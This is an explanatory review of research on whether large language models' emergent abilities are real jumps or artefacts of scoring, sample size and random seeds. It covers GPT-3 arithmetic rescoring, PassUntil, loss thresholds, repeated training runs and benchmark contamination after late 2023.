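Raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 7 points to the share of exact answers, while the smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.95 adds more than 40. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in $p$. A model that improves steadily would therefore seem, when scored on exact answers, to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task all at once.

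The curve $p^5$ is smooth but steep, and it looks like a sudden jump when the tested models are far apart in size. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independent errors is false and use it only as an approximation.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress in another way. The model gets a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, so a shift from 30 to 32 per cent can turn a wrong answer into a right one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, puts this as a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of model size, and a pass mark $\tau$:

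$$A_s = \mathbf{1}\{a \log s + b > \tau\}$$

On a single item, $A_s$ jumps from 0 to 1 when the hidden score reaches the pass mark $\tau$, even though the hidden score rises steadily with model size $s$. The average over a whole benchmark jumps only if many items reach their pass marks at about the same size, and otherwise it climbs gradually.

### GPT-3's sums, rescored and retested

Schaeffer and colleagues could test their account on GPT-3 because OpenAI gave the public access to it. The models available in March 2023, which included versions trained further to follow instructions (InstructGPT), had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion or 175 billion parameters. The researchers had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

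They first scored the same outputs in two ways. Exact accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. Performance improved smoothly with size when measured by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. Since the outputs were identical, the difference could only come from the scoring.

The next test kept exact accuracy but used more items. A small model may have a tiny chance of success that a short test can't detect. If $p$ is 0.2, for example, a model gets a five-token answer right 0.03 per cent of the time. On a test of 100 items it would score zero in 97 cases out of 100, and it would need about 9,400 items to have a 95 per cent chance of getting even one right. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, so even the small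 ones had some ability. The scores rose with size roughly as the mathematical model predicts.

Finally, they varied answer length. Each extra digit cut accuracy by a roughly constant factor and added a roughly constant amount to the edit distance, as $p^k$ and $k(1-p)$ imply.

These tests are strong evidence that the flat part of GPT-3's arithmetic curve was partly an effect of measurement, but weaker evidence about the steep part. Wei places the original spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Schaeffer and colleagues had no model between 6.7 and 175 billion. A curve through those two points looks smooth even if performance jumped somewhere in the 26-fold gap between them.

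### Jumps in BIG-bench and in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-bench results for other developers' models, which weren't open to the public. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should appear under any sensible scoring rule, while a jump caused by scoring should appear only under certain rules. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92 per cent of the jumps in Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade.

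That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used each metric, because a metric used more often will produce more jumps of every kind. The count also depends on the cut-off for a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. Their breakthroughness is 8.5, too low to count as a jump in this analysis, although the last step is 70 points.

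Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on LaMDA's outputs, which BIG-bench had published. When they switched to the Brier score on tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score, where lower is better, adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and its true value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others.

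Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting better at the task. Suppose four options are correct equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25 per cent gets a better score of 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. As models grow, they may become less overconfident, and their Brier scores will then improve smoothly while they are still guessing.

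Du and colleagues calculated the score for pure guessing on the four LaMDA tasks and concluded that only the largest model beat it. They had to assume that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If Du and colleagues are right, the LaMDA results are evidence for a threshold rather than against one.

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images rebuilt to within a strict error limit rose sharply. Networks that read handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when they had to read several in a row correctly to score a point. A scoring rule alone can therefore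 create the kind of curve that Wei and colleagues published, though these experiments don't establish whether it created any particular one.

Chance may account for some of the others. At least 220 BIG-bench tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations, and some will show a jump by chance. The paper puts the total at about a million, which is an arithmetic error.

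The preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* said the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The final version says, more cautiously, that it may be responsible for some of the claimed abilities and that large language models may still have real emergent abilities.

### Whether partial credit is the right measure

Wei's main reply is that people want exact answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and giving 37 more credit than −2.591 doesn't help test whether a model can add. Wei adds that any rule for assigning partial credit would be arbitrary.

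This is a fair point about usefulness, and it matters for safety too. If a harmful task fails unless every one of its many steps succeeds, the danger can rise as abruptly as $p^k$ does. But a smooth measure would still be valuable if people could use it to predict the jump. Wei agrees, but says he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He and his colleagues had found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved in small models whose scores were still near random, but they couldn't use it to predict where the scores would rise.

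He also disputes that smooth scoring always removes the jump. In IPA transliteration the loss itself has a large kink, and on some tasks several measures that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the exact score. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also rejects the claim that the jumps "evaporate", and lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table and some translation tasks as still discontinuous.

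### Counting rare successes

Since partial credit changes what the test measures, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the exact-answer rule in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. To measure success rates more finely, they added attempts at each item, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had added items. Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer an item repeatedly until it has succeeded a set number of times, $r$. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and allowed up to about 100,000 attempts, which let them detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

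With so few successes, the estimate is rough and on average too high. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 10,000 and counting stops at the first success, the average estimate is about 9 in 10,000, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. The relative error shrinks as models improve, so growth from small to large models looks somewhat more gradual than it is.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. From the scaling law for the loss they derived a law for the success rate:

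$$PU(N) = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log(-\log PU) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

$PU$ is the PassUntil estimate, and $\alpha$ is now positive. This is the $p^k$ curve in different notation, and taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line. To predict the largest model's results, the researchers fitted the smaller models' results separately for each item. Where successes were too rare, they used the loss on the correct answer instead.

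| Task | Training data | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| HumanEval | Code and text | 4.402% | 4.279% |
| Date Understanding | Code and text | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie | Code and text | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The headline error, 0.05 per cent of the measured value, is the smallest of the four. In Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability, models name a film from a row of emoji. The prediction for this task was 19 per cent too high. That is still much closer than anyone could get from scores of zero, and it partly meets Wei's demand for a measure that predicts. But the largest model solved only about one Emoji Movie attempt in 400, so Hu and colleagues had predicted progress only along the part of the curve that ordinary tests show as flat, before the steep part.

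Hu and colleagues tested models on eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the law predicts, by a widening margin, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the curve.

Multiplying the success rates of several steps can't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law at its own rate, the combined success rate grows more slowly than the law predicts as models get bigger, because the hardest step limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task and that a faster-improving one dominates at larger sizes. A formula with two mechanisms fit the data better than the simple law, but it has four adjustable numbers instead of two, and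 each task had only 20 questions.

PassUntil also doesn't work on tests where guessing earns points. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time, which hides any small real skill. Researchers needed another approach for tests like MMLU.

### A threshold in the training loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted each score against the model's training loss instead of its size.

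On each of the 12 benchmarks, the three models' scores fell on the same curve, so a small model after long training did as well as a larger one at the same loss. Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, stayed close to chance on all four, as one would expect if small or briefly trained models don't reach that loss.

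The threshold also appeared with other scoring methods. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct answer stayed flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose below it. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the threshold it was no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. In a study by Xia and colleagues, the probability of correct options rose smoothly on almost all BIG-bench tasks. Du and colleagues point out that the probability of wrong options rose too, and that the two separated only towards the end of training.

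Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually. What Du and colleagues found is therefore a change of slope and not a sudden change of level. If all models train on the same amount of text, the loss follows

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss that any size could reach. A threshold $\eta$ in the loss then corresponds to a threshold in size:

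$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha_N}$$

Training on more text lowers the loss at a given model size, and so lowers $N^*$. This would explain how Chinchilla could match Gopher on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters.

A loss of 2.2 in GPT-3 isn't comparable to a loss of 2.2 in LaMDA, however, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues checked two outside families, Meta's LLaMA and the Pythia series. In both, models of different sizes mostly followed a common curve on benchmarks that improve smoothly. But neither family could confirm the threshold, because the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta hadn't released LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints. The models that align at 2.2 share one training recipe and one body of text, so they replicate the result across sizes but not across developers.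 Du and colleagues also note that further training on instructions can raise scores on both benchmarks, so a model's score doesn't depend only on its original training loss.

### Later work on more models

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the old benchmarks. Accuracy again stayed flat and then rose on MMLU, on BIG-bench arithmetic and on BIG-bench's Persian questions. They then rescored the answers using a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. This score, too, can improve while a model is still guessing. With four equally frequent answers, the average penalty is 0.75 for a model that is always certain of the first option and 0.56 for one that gives every option 25 per cent. The curve for the Persian questions became smooth, perhaps partly because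 the score can improve in this way, but the curves for MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

The arithmetic result and the smooth one that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from GPT-3 come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Wu and Lo's models chose among given answers, while GPT-3 wrote its own and received credit for each correct token. A continuous score can also rise steeply, as $p^5$ does.

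To explain the flat stretch, Wu and Lo sorted the questions by how well the models below the threshold had done on them. As those models grew, they got better and then worse at the easy questions, but worse and then better at the hard ones. These opposite trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began to improve again, when the average rose sharply. One hard MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't flow". Models trained with less than about 3 × 10²² FLOPs gave an average probability of 18 per cent to the correct answer and 29 per cent to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that reads slightly better but still overlooks the negation would do worse on such a question.

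Wu and Lo also used this pattern to predict the jump. Using only models below the threshold, they fitted separate curves to the results on easy and hard questions, extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. They report that this captured the rise well on three benchmarks. However, they had located the threshold by eye on the complete curve, so they were reconstructing past jumps rather than forecasting new ones.

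Others have questioned what the rising scores measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study by Lu and colleagues that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a similar argument that larger models get predictably better at using such examples and following instructions. Even if this explains the higher scores, they could still rise abruptly. The same paper notes that some researchers call any ability emergent if the model wasn't explicitly trained for it, even without a jump.

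There is also new evidence of abrupt change under continuous measures. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several such measures, including word length and vocabulary, and concludes that the networks had reorganised internally. These measures describe text, not task performance, so the finding doesn't replicate any of the 2022 abilities. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error score, small models trained with different seeds still fell into separate clusters.

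The textbooks and surveys of 2026 haven't settled the dispute. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the evidence for a jump as stronger if the jump survives changes of metric, prompt and item subset, and if researchers can identify a mechanism. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic doesn't survive a change of metric. The jump on MMLU does, in both Du and colleagues' models and Wu and Lo's, but splitting the items by difficulty shows that performance was already changing where the overall score was flat.

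## The same model trained hundreds of times with different random seeds

Nearly every curve in the dispute over emergent abilities uses one training run per model size, so part of a jump may be luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* by training the same small networks hundreds of times with different random seeds. Their February 2026 revision, the source of the breakthroughness formula, added an experiment on English grammar.

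### Counting and adding beyond the training length

The first two tasks are simple enough for a small network to learn from scratch. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The training sequences had at most 30 numbers, and the test sequences had 60. In the addition task, the network trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add numbers of 40 digits. It wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, and every digit came with a label for its position. Earlier researchers had found that these two changes help networks add numbers longer than any they trained on.

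The extra length makes the tests informative. A network that hasn't learned a general method can still do well on familiar lengths, but it will fail on longer ones.

Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the networks by changing the number of layers and the number of attention heads in each layer. An attention head sets how much the network draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. At each size, they trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add, using the same settings but different seeds.

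At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some networks adding 40-digit numbers well, others almost never getting one right, and few in between.

The researchers then drew one curve per seed across the sizes, as most scaling studies do. For counting, the curve for seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness of all 250, staying flat and then jumping. The curve for seed 205 had the highest linearity and climbed steadily. A paper that used seed 93 would have reported an emergent ability, while one that used seed 205 would have reported ordinary progress. Because these two seeds are extremes, they show how much the curves can differ but not how often a seed produces a jump.

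Both curve shapes come from the same two clusters of scores. The curve jumps when the run at one size falls in the low cluster and the run at the next size falls in the high one. It climbs smoothly when successive runs fall in the same cluster, because scores within a cluster change gradually with size.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues compared several summaries of the 200 runs at each size. The mode, or most common result, jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored at least 20 per cent and the average score among those runs also rose more gradually, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers.

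### What one run per size can show

Suppose a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5, and the chance of success rises from 0.3 at one model size to 0.7 at the next. The mean score then rises from 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 5 = 30.5 to 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 5 = 64.5, although every run scores either 90 or 5 and none is near either mean.

An observer with one run at each size sees one of three things:

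| Smaller model | Larger model | Probability | What the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | A leap from 5 to 90 |
| Same result as the larger | Same result as the smaller | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% | No change |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | A collapse from 90 to 5 |

A few more runs won't necessarily show that the change is gradual. With eleven runs at each size, the median run has a 92 per cent chance of failing at the smaller size and a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at the larger size. A researcher who reports medians will therefore see the full jump from 5 to 90 about 85 per cent of the time, more often than with single runs. The mean of eleven runs shows the gradual change better, but its standard error is still about 12 points.

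Now suppose there are five sizes, with the same two in the middle.

| Size | Chance of success | Mean score | Most common score | Share of one-run series with a single, lasting leap at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 5 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 30.5 | 5 | 17% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 64.5 | 90 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 81.5 | 90 | 17% |

If many laboratories used the same recipe to train one model per size, about three-quarters would see a single clean jump in score, but they would disagree about the size at which it happened. For the remaining quarter, the score would either stay low at every size or rise and later collapse.

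The chance of success doesn't always grow with size either. When Zhao and colleagues widened their counting networks, mean accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. It fell because a smaller share of runs succeeded, meaning they reached at least 50 per cent accuracy. Among the successful runs, mean accuracy kept improving throughout. Researchers have seen similar U-shaped curves in large language models, but they usually have only one run per size and so can't check whether the cause is the same.

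### The smallest size at which any run succeeds

In the invented table, size 2 is the smallest at which any run succeeds, but most runs fail until size 4. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on addition. They call the smallest size at which any run succeeds the task's minimum capacity, which was three layers when they varied depth and two heads per layer when they varied width. The mode jumped only at a larger size, where success became more common than failure.

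They located the minimum with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two whole sets of results are. With $n$ runs at each of two sizes, one sorts both sets of scores from lowest to highest, pairs them off in order and calculates

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\right)^2}$$

where $x_{(i)}$ and $y_{(i)}$ are the $i$-th lowest scores at the two sizes. If four runs score 5, 5, 5 and 90 at one size and 5, 90, 90 and 90 at another, two of the four pairs differ by 85 points and the distance is about 60.

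They measured the distance between each size and the largest one. In the invented table, this distance would fall from 81 at size 1 to 76, 66, 38 and then 0, changing little when the first successes appear. In the addition networks, it dropped sharply at the minimum capacity because a substantial group of successful runs appeared at once. There was no intermediate size at which the failing runs improved gradually.

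These results still show a jump in what is possible, and it comes earlier than the jump most single-run curves would show. Zhao and colleagues wrote in their plain-language summary for the ICML conference that the switch "isn't really sudden at all", which is too strong for their own addition results. We also can't examine the step in depth more closely, because a network can't have two and a half layers.

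Extra seeds don't help below the minimum. All 250 single-layer counting networks, whatever their width, were nearly perfect on sequences of the trained length but failed on sequences of length 60.

Above the minimum, the network is large enough to hold a solution, but training has to find it. Suppose, as a deliberately simple model, that a task needs two attention heads to learn suitable patterns, and that each of a network's $H$ heads does so with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

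$$P(H) = 1 - (1-q)^H - Hq(1-q)^{H-1}$$

With $q$ = 0.3, this gives:

| Heads | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0% | 9% | 35% | 58% | 74% | 91% |

The network needs at least two heads to do the task. With exactly two, both have to learn the right thing, so most runs fail. Most runs succeed only once the network has about six heads, several more than it needs.

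This gap could help a developer who wants warning of a new ability. If a tenth of runs succeed at some small size, a developer who trains one model has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the ability, while one who trains twenty has an 88 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The number of runs also affects published thresholds, because a laboratory that trains five models at each size and reports the best will find the ability at a smaller size than one that trains a single model.

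### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The counting and addition tests gave credit only for exact answers. This kind of scoring can turn steady progress into a jump in scores, and it can also widen the differences between runs. If errors on different digits are independent, a network that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get 1.5 per cent of 40-digit answers right, while one that gets each digit right 99.9 per cent of the time will get 96 per cent right.

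Zhao and colleagues therefore rescored the runs on a continuous scale. They took the lowest probability the network gave to any correct token in each test sequence, then averaged these values across sequences. They chose the lowest because mistakes are rare and an average over every token would hide them. The addition networks still formed two clusters. The counting networks did too, but less distinctly because the failing runs were spread over a wider range. The measure has no pass mark, but it is still demanding because it depends on the correct token to which the network gave the lowest probability in each sequence.

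For a more realistic case, they used MMLU and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training even these models from scratch dozens of times would be very expensive. Instead, the researchers assigned new random values to the parameters of the last attention layer and the output layer, which converts the network's result into probabilities for the next token. They then trained the whole model further on English news and MMLU practice questions, mixed in varying proportions. They expected the two kinds of text to compete for the model's limited capacity, with the outcome depending on the starting values and the order of the data.

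The main text reports 80 such copies for both models, but an appendix reports only 20 per mixture for the larger one because of limited computing power. The evidence from Qwen2.5-0.5B is therefore firmer.

The copies again formed clusters in accuracy, and the clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss. To check that these weren't just irregularities in a small sample, they used Hartigan's dip test:

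$$D = \min_{U}\,\max_x\,\lvert F_n(x) - U(x)\rvert$$

$F_n(x)$ is the share of runs that score $x$ or less, and $U$ is the corresponding curve for a single-peaked distribution. $D$ is the largest gap between $F_n$ and the $U$ that fits it best. For MMLU the p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would very rarely produce a gap that large. The test rejects a single cluster but doesn't show how many there are.

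The continuous loss separated some groups that accuracy had lumped together, particularly among weak copies that had trained on few practice questions. If the scoring rule had created the clusters, they should have merged under this measure. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth, nearly symmetrical peak. Runs with similar training loss, the figure that developers watch during training, can therefore differ sharply on a particular test.

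It is less clear what the successful copies had learned. A good MMLU score requires both knowledge of the subjects and the ability to answer in the required format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden rises on such tests to the format. All copies of a model began with the same knowledge in their untouched layers, so the clusters probably separate copies that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question from those that hadn't. They provide little evidence about whether models acquire knowledge of law or history by chance.

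### Two rules for forming a question

In the grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to turn statements into questions, using artificial English sentences and 80 random seeds for each setting. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move," a network that follows English grammar moves the main auxiliary verb and produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

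Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data. They gave different answers on the test sentences, so a network scored close to 100 per cent if it had learned the grammatical rule and close to 0 if it had learned to move the first auxiliary. Both kinds of network would have scored nearly full marks on an ordinary test with sentences like those in training.

The training data also contained statements that the network only had to copy. Some had a clause embedded in the middle, which encourages the network to learn the grammatical rule. When these made up 10 per cent of the copied statements, the mean score jumped from near 0 to 80 per cent. At that point some runs still scored 0 and the others scored between 80 and 100 per cent. Even when all the copied statements had an embedded clause, some runs learned the wrong rule.

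Size had a different effect here than in addition. With 90 per cent helpful statements, the three-layer networks' scores formed a single cluster around 70 per cent, and few reached 100. Most of the six-layer networks scored 100, but some scored 0. The larger networks applied a rule more consistently, even when it was the wrong one. Someone who trained one network of each size would usually see the score rise by about 30 points with size, but would occasionally see it fall by about 70.

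### Skills that appear at different times

All these experiments compare finished networks. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead studied when a skill appears during training, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. These are very probably the same fifty runs as in PolyPythias, since the sizes, seeds and checkpoints match.

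The tests covered four elementary skills: copying a string that appeared earlier in the prompt, completing a word using its earlier occurrence, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt. A skill counted as present once the model's most likely next token was correct.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, while all ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different points in training. The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 training steps. Because probability is a continuous measure, the jump can't be explained by counting an answer as correct only when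 the right token ranks first.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the last checkpoint without a skill and the first one with it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded how each head in the later checkpoint distributed its attention over the tokens. Then, for each head, they reran the earlier checkpoint with only that head's attention pattern replaced by the later version, and measured how much the probability of the right token rose. After excluding heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token, they transferred the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects.

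This restored most of the missing performance. The earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed to use the information, but it attended to the wrong tokens. No single head was responsible. Copying, for example, depended on one head that attended to the previous token and another that found the earlier occurrence of the string.

Choosing the 16 most effective heads on the same prompt somewhat exaggerates their importance. For the 410-million-parameter model, Baherwani and colleagues compared this choice with those made on other copying prompts. On average, the chosen sets overlapped about 4.7 times as much as random sets would, though in one seed the figure was only 1.4. The comparison includes only the seven of ten seeds that could copy on every prompt. All ten had passed on the original prompt, so success on that prompt overstated how many runs could copy in general.

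An artificial task helps explain why such learning is abrupt. The network receives a row of 0s and 1s and must predict, for each position in a second row, whether a hidden set of positions in the first row contains an odd number of 1s. If the answer depends on three positions and the network uses only two of them, it can do no better than guess, so its performance stays flat until it finds the whole set.

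There are 70 possible sets of four positions out of 8, 12,870 sets of eight out of 16, and about 600 million sets of sixteen out of 32. Baherwani and colleagues found that their networks could learn any version with 8 positions. With 16, they struggled when the answer depended on about half of the positions. With 32, they could learn little within 10,000 training steps except the versions that used one position or all 32. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right positions, networks that had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps learned the task in under 1,000.

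More attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. The two-head calculation above is based on this idea, which remains a hypothesis, and in the Pythia models the number of heads grows together with everything else.

### Why fifty runs can look stable

*PolyPythias*, by contrast, found that training is largely stable across seeds. Runs of the same model size reached similar accuracy on eight common benchmarks. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both with 410 million parameters. In both, the training loss had spiked and performance had dropped suddenly, so the cause was a breakdown in training rather than a missed skill.

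Every model at every size scored at chance on four of the eight benchmarks, so those four can't show whether skill varies between runs. The evidence of stability comes from the other four, which cover easy science questions, predicting the last word of a passage and common sense about physical objects.

Those benchmarks average many questions that draw on many skills. Suppose a score depended equally on 100 skills, and each run had a 50% chance of learning each one, independently. The standard deviation between runs would be 50 points on any one skill, but 50/√100, or 5 points, on the whole benchmark. Baherwani and colleagues take a similar view of the training loss, following a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a smooth curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains. Averaging doesn't reduce the variation between runs when one skill determines the whole score, as using the answer format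 correctly seems to do for MMLU in the Qwen experiment.

There are signs of this hidden variation in *PolyPythias* itself. Its measure of agreement between two runs is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which the runs choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25 per cent, two runs therefore give the same answer to only about 62 per cent of the questions, even if their scores are the same.

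Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds at each PolyPythias size by measuring how much their next-token probabilities differed on ordinary text. The runs first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they diverged as they began to use context, although every model's loss kept falling. The larger models later became more alike again. By the end, the runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words than they had before training.

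Models trained with different seeds will therefore score similarly on a benchmark made up mostly of common words and easy questions, but may score very differently on a test of one unusual skill. The differences also depend on when the models are tested. Once every run has learned a skill, as all ten did with copying at the two largest sizes, the final scores no longer show how much the runs once differed.

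Some skills do emerge at similar points in training across seeds. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied whether Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the differences between a model's internal representations of the word matched people's judgements of how related the meanings were. They compared nine seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, and performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints in all of them. The most important attention head also changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed, although it was in the third layer in about half of them and in the fourth layer in the others.

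The random seed therefore has a large effect on only some abilities. Developers have to measure that effect separately for each skill, because they can't infer it from the stability of an overall score.

### How far the results reach

All of this evidence comes from small models. Each counting or addition network could train on a single graphics processor within six hours. Baherwani and colleagues studied Pythia models with less than half a billion parameters, and they leave open whether their findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated skills.

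The Qwen models are larger, but the experiment on them isn't equivalent to training 80 models from scratch. Every copy of a model kept the same earlier layers, so the results leave out any differences that would have arisen during the original training. Briefly retraining after erasing layers might also create differences that full training would not, so the experiment could understate or overstate how much independently trained models vary. Comparing the two sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the smaller model went through its data twice and the larger one five times.

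The largest set of repeated runs that *PolyPythias* mentions is ten 7-billion-parameter models, which Madaan and colleagues trained on 210 billion tokens each without releasing the checkpoints. No developer appears to have published a comparable series for a frontier model. If the pattern in small models continues, chance would have little effect on the skills that a frontier model learns easily and the most effect on those it can only just learn. Reported jumps usually involve the latter, and outsiders generally have only one model of each size to judge them by.

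## The rise in MMLU and GSM8K scores after late 2023

Chance in a single training run can't explain a jump that many developers' models make at about the same time. Around the end of 2023, openly available models began to score much higher on MMLU and GSM8K than earlier models trained with as much computing power. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this rise in 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. All were base models, which have had their main training on text but no further training as chatbots. At equal compute, the models trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K than the older ones.

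The newer models came from at least eight developers, including Google, Meta and Alibaba, so one company's unusual training method can't explain the rise either, though a practice that several companies adopted at about the same time could explain it.

### How the regression measures the gap

Many newer models also used more compute, so a comparison of plain averages would mix the two effects. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. By this formula, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

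$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, which is 25 per cent on MMLU's four-option questions and about zero on GSM8K, where the model has to write a number. $C$ is the training compute, and $c_e$, the point of emergence, is the logarithm of the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. Below that point the first term is zero, and above it accuracy rises by $\alpha$ for each unit of log compute. $N$ is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average gap between newer and older models with the same compute. $\varepsilon$ is again the unexplained part of the score.

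Suppose that MMLU scores stay at the guessing level up to 10²² FLOPs and then rise by 15 points (an invented slope) for every tenfold increase in compute. The equation would predict a score of 40 for an older model with 10²³ FLOPs and 47.3 for a newer model with the same compute.

The equation allows the level to change but not the slope, and it adds the same $\theta$ to every newer model, even one too small to do better than guessing. It still explains 94 per cent of the variation in MMLU scores and 90 per cent in GSM8K scores. The standard errors account for the similarity of models in the same family.

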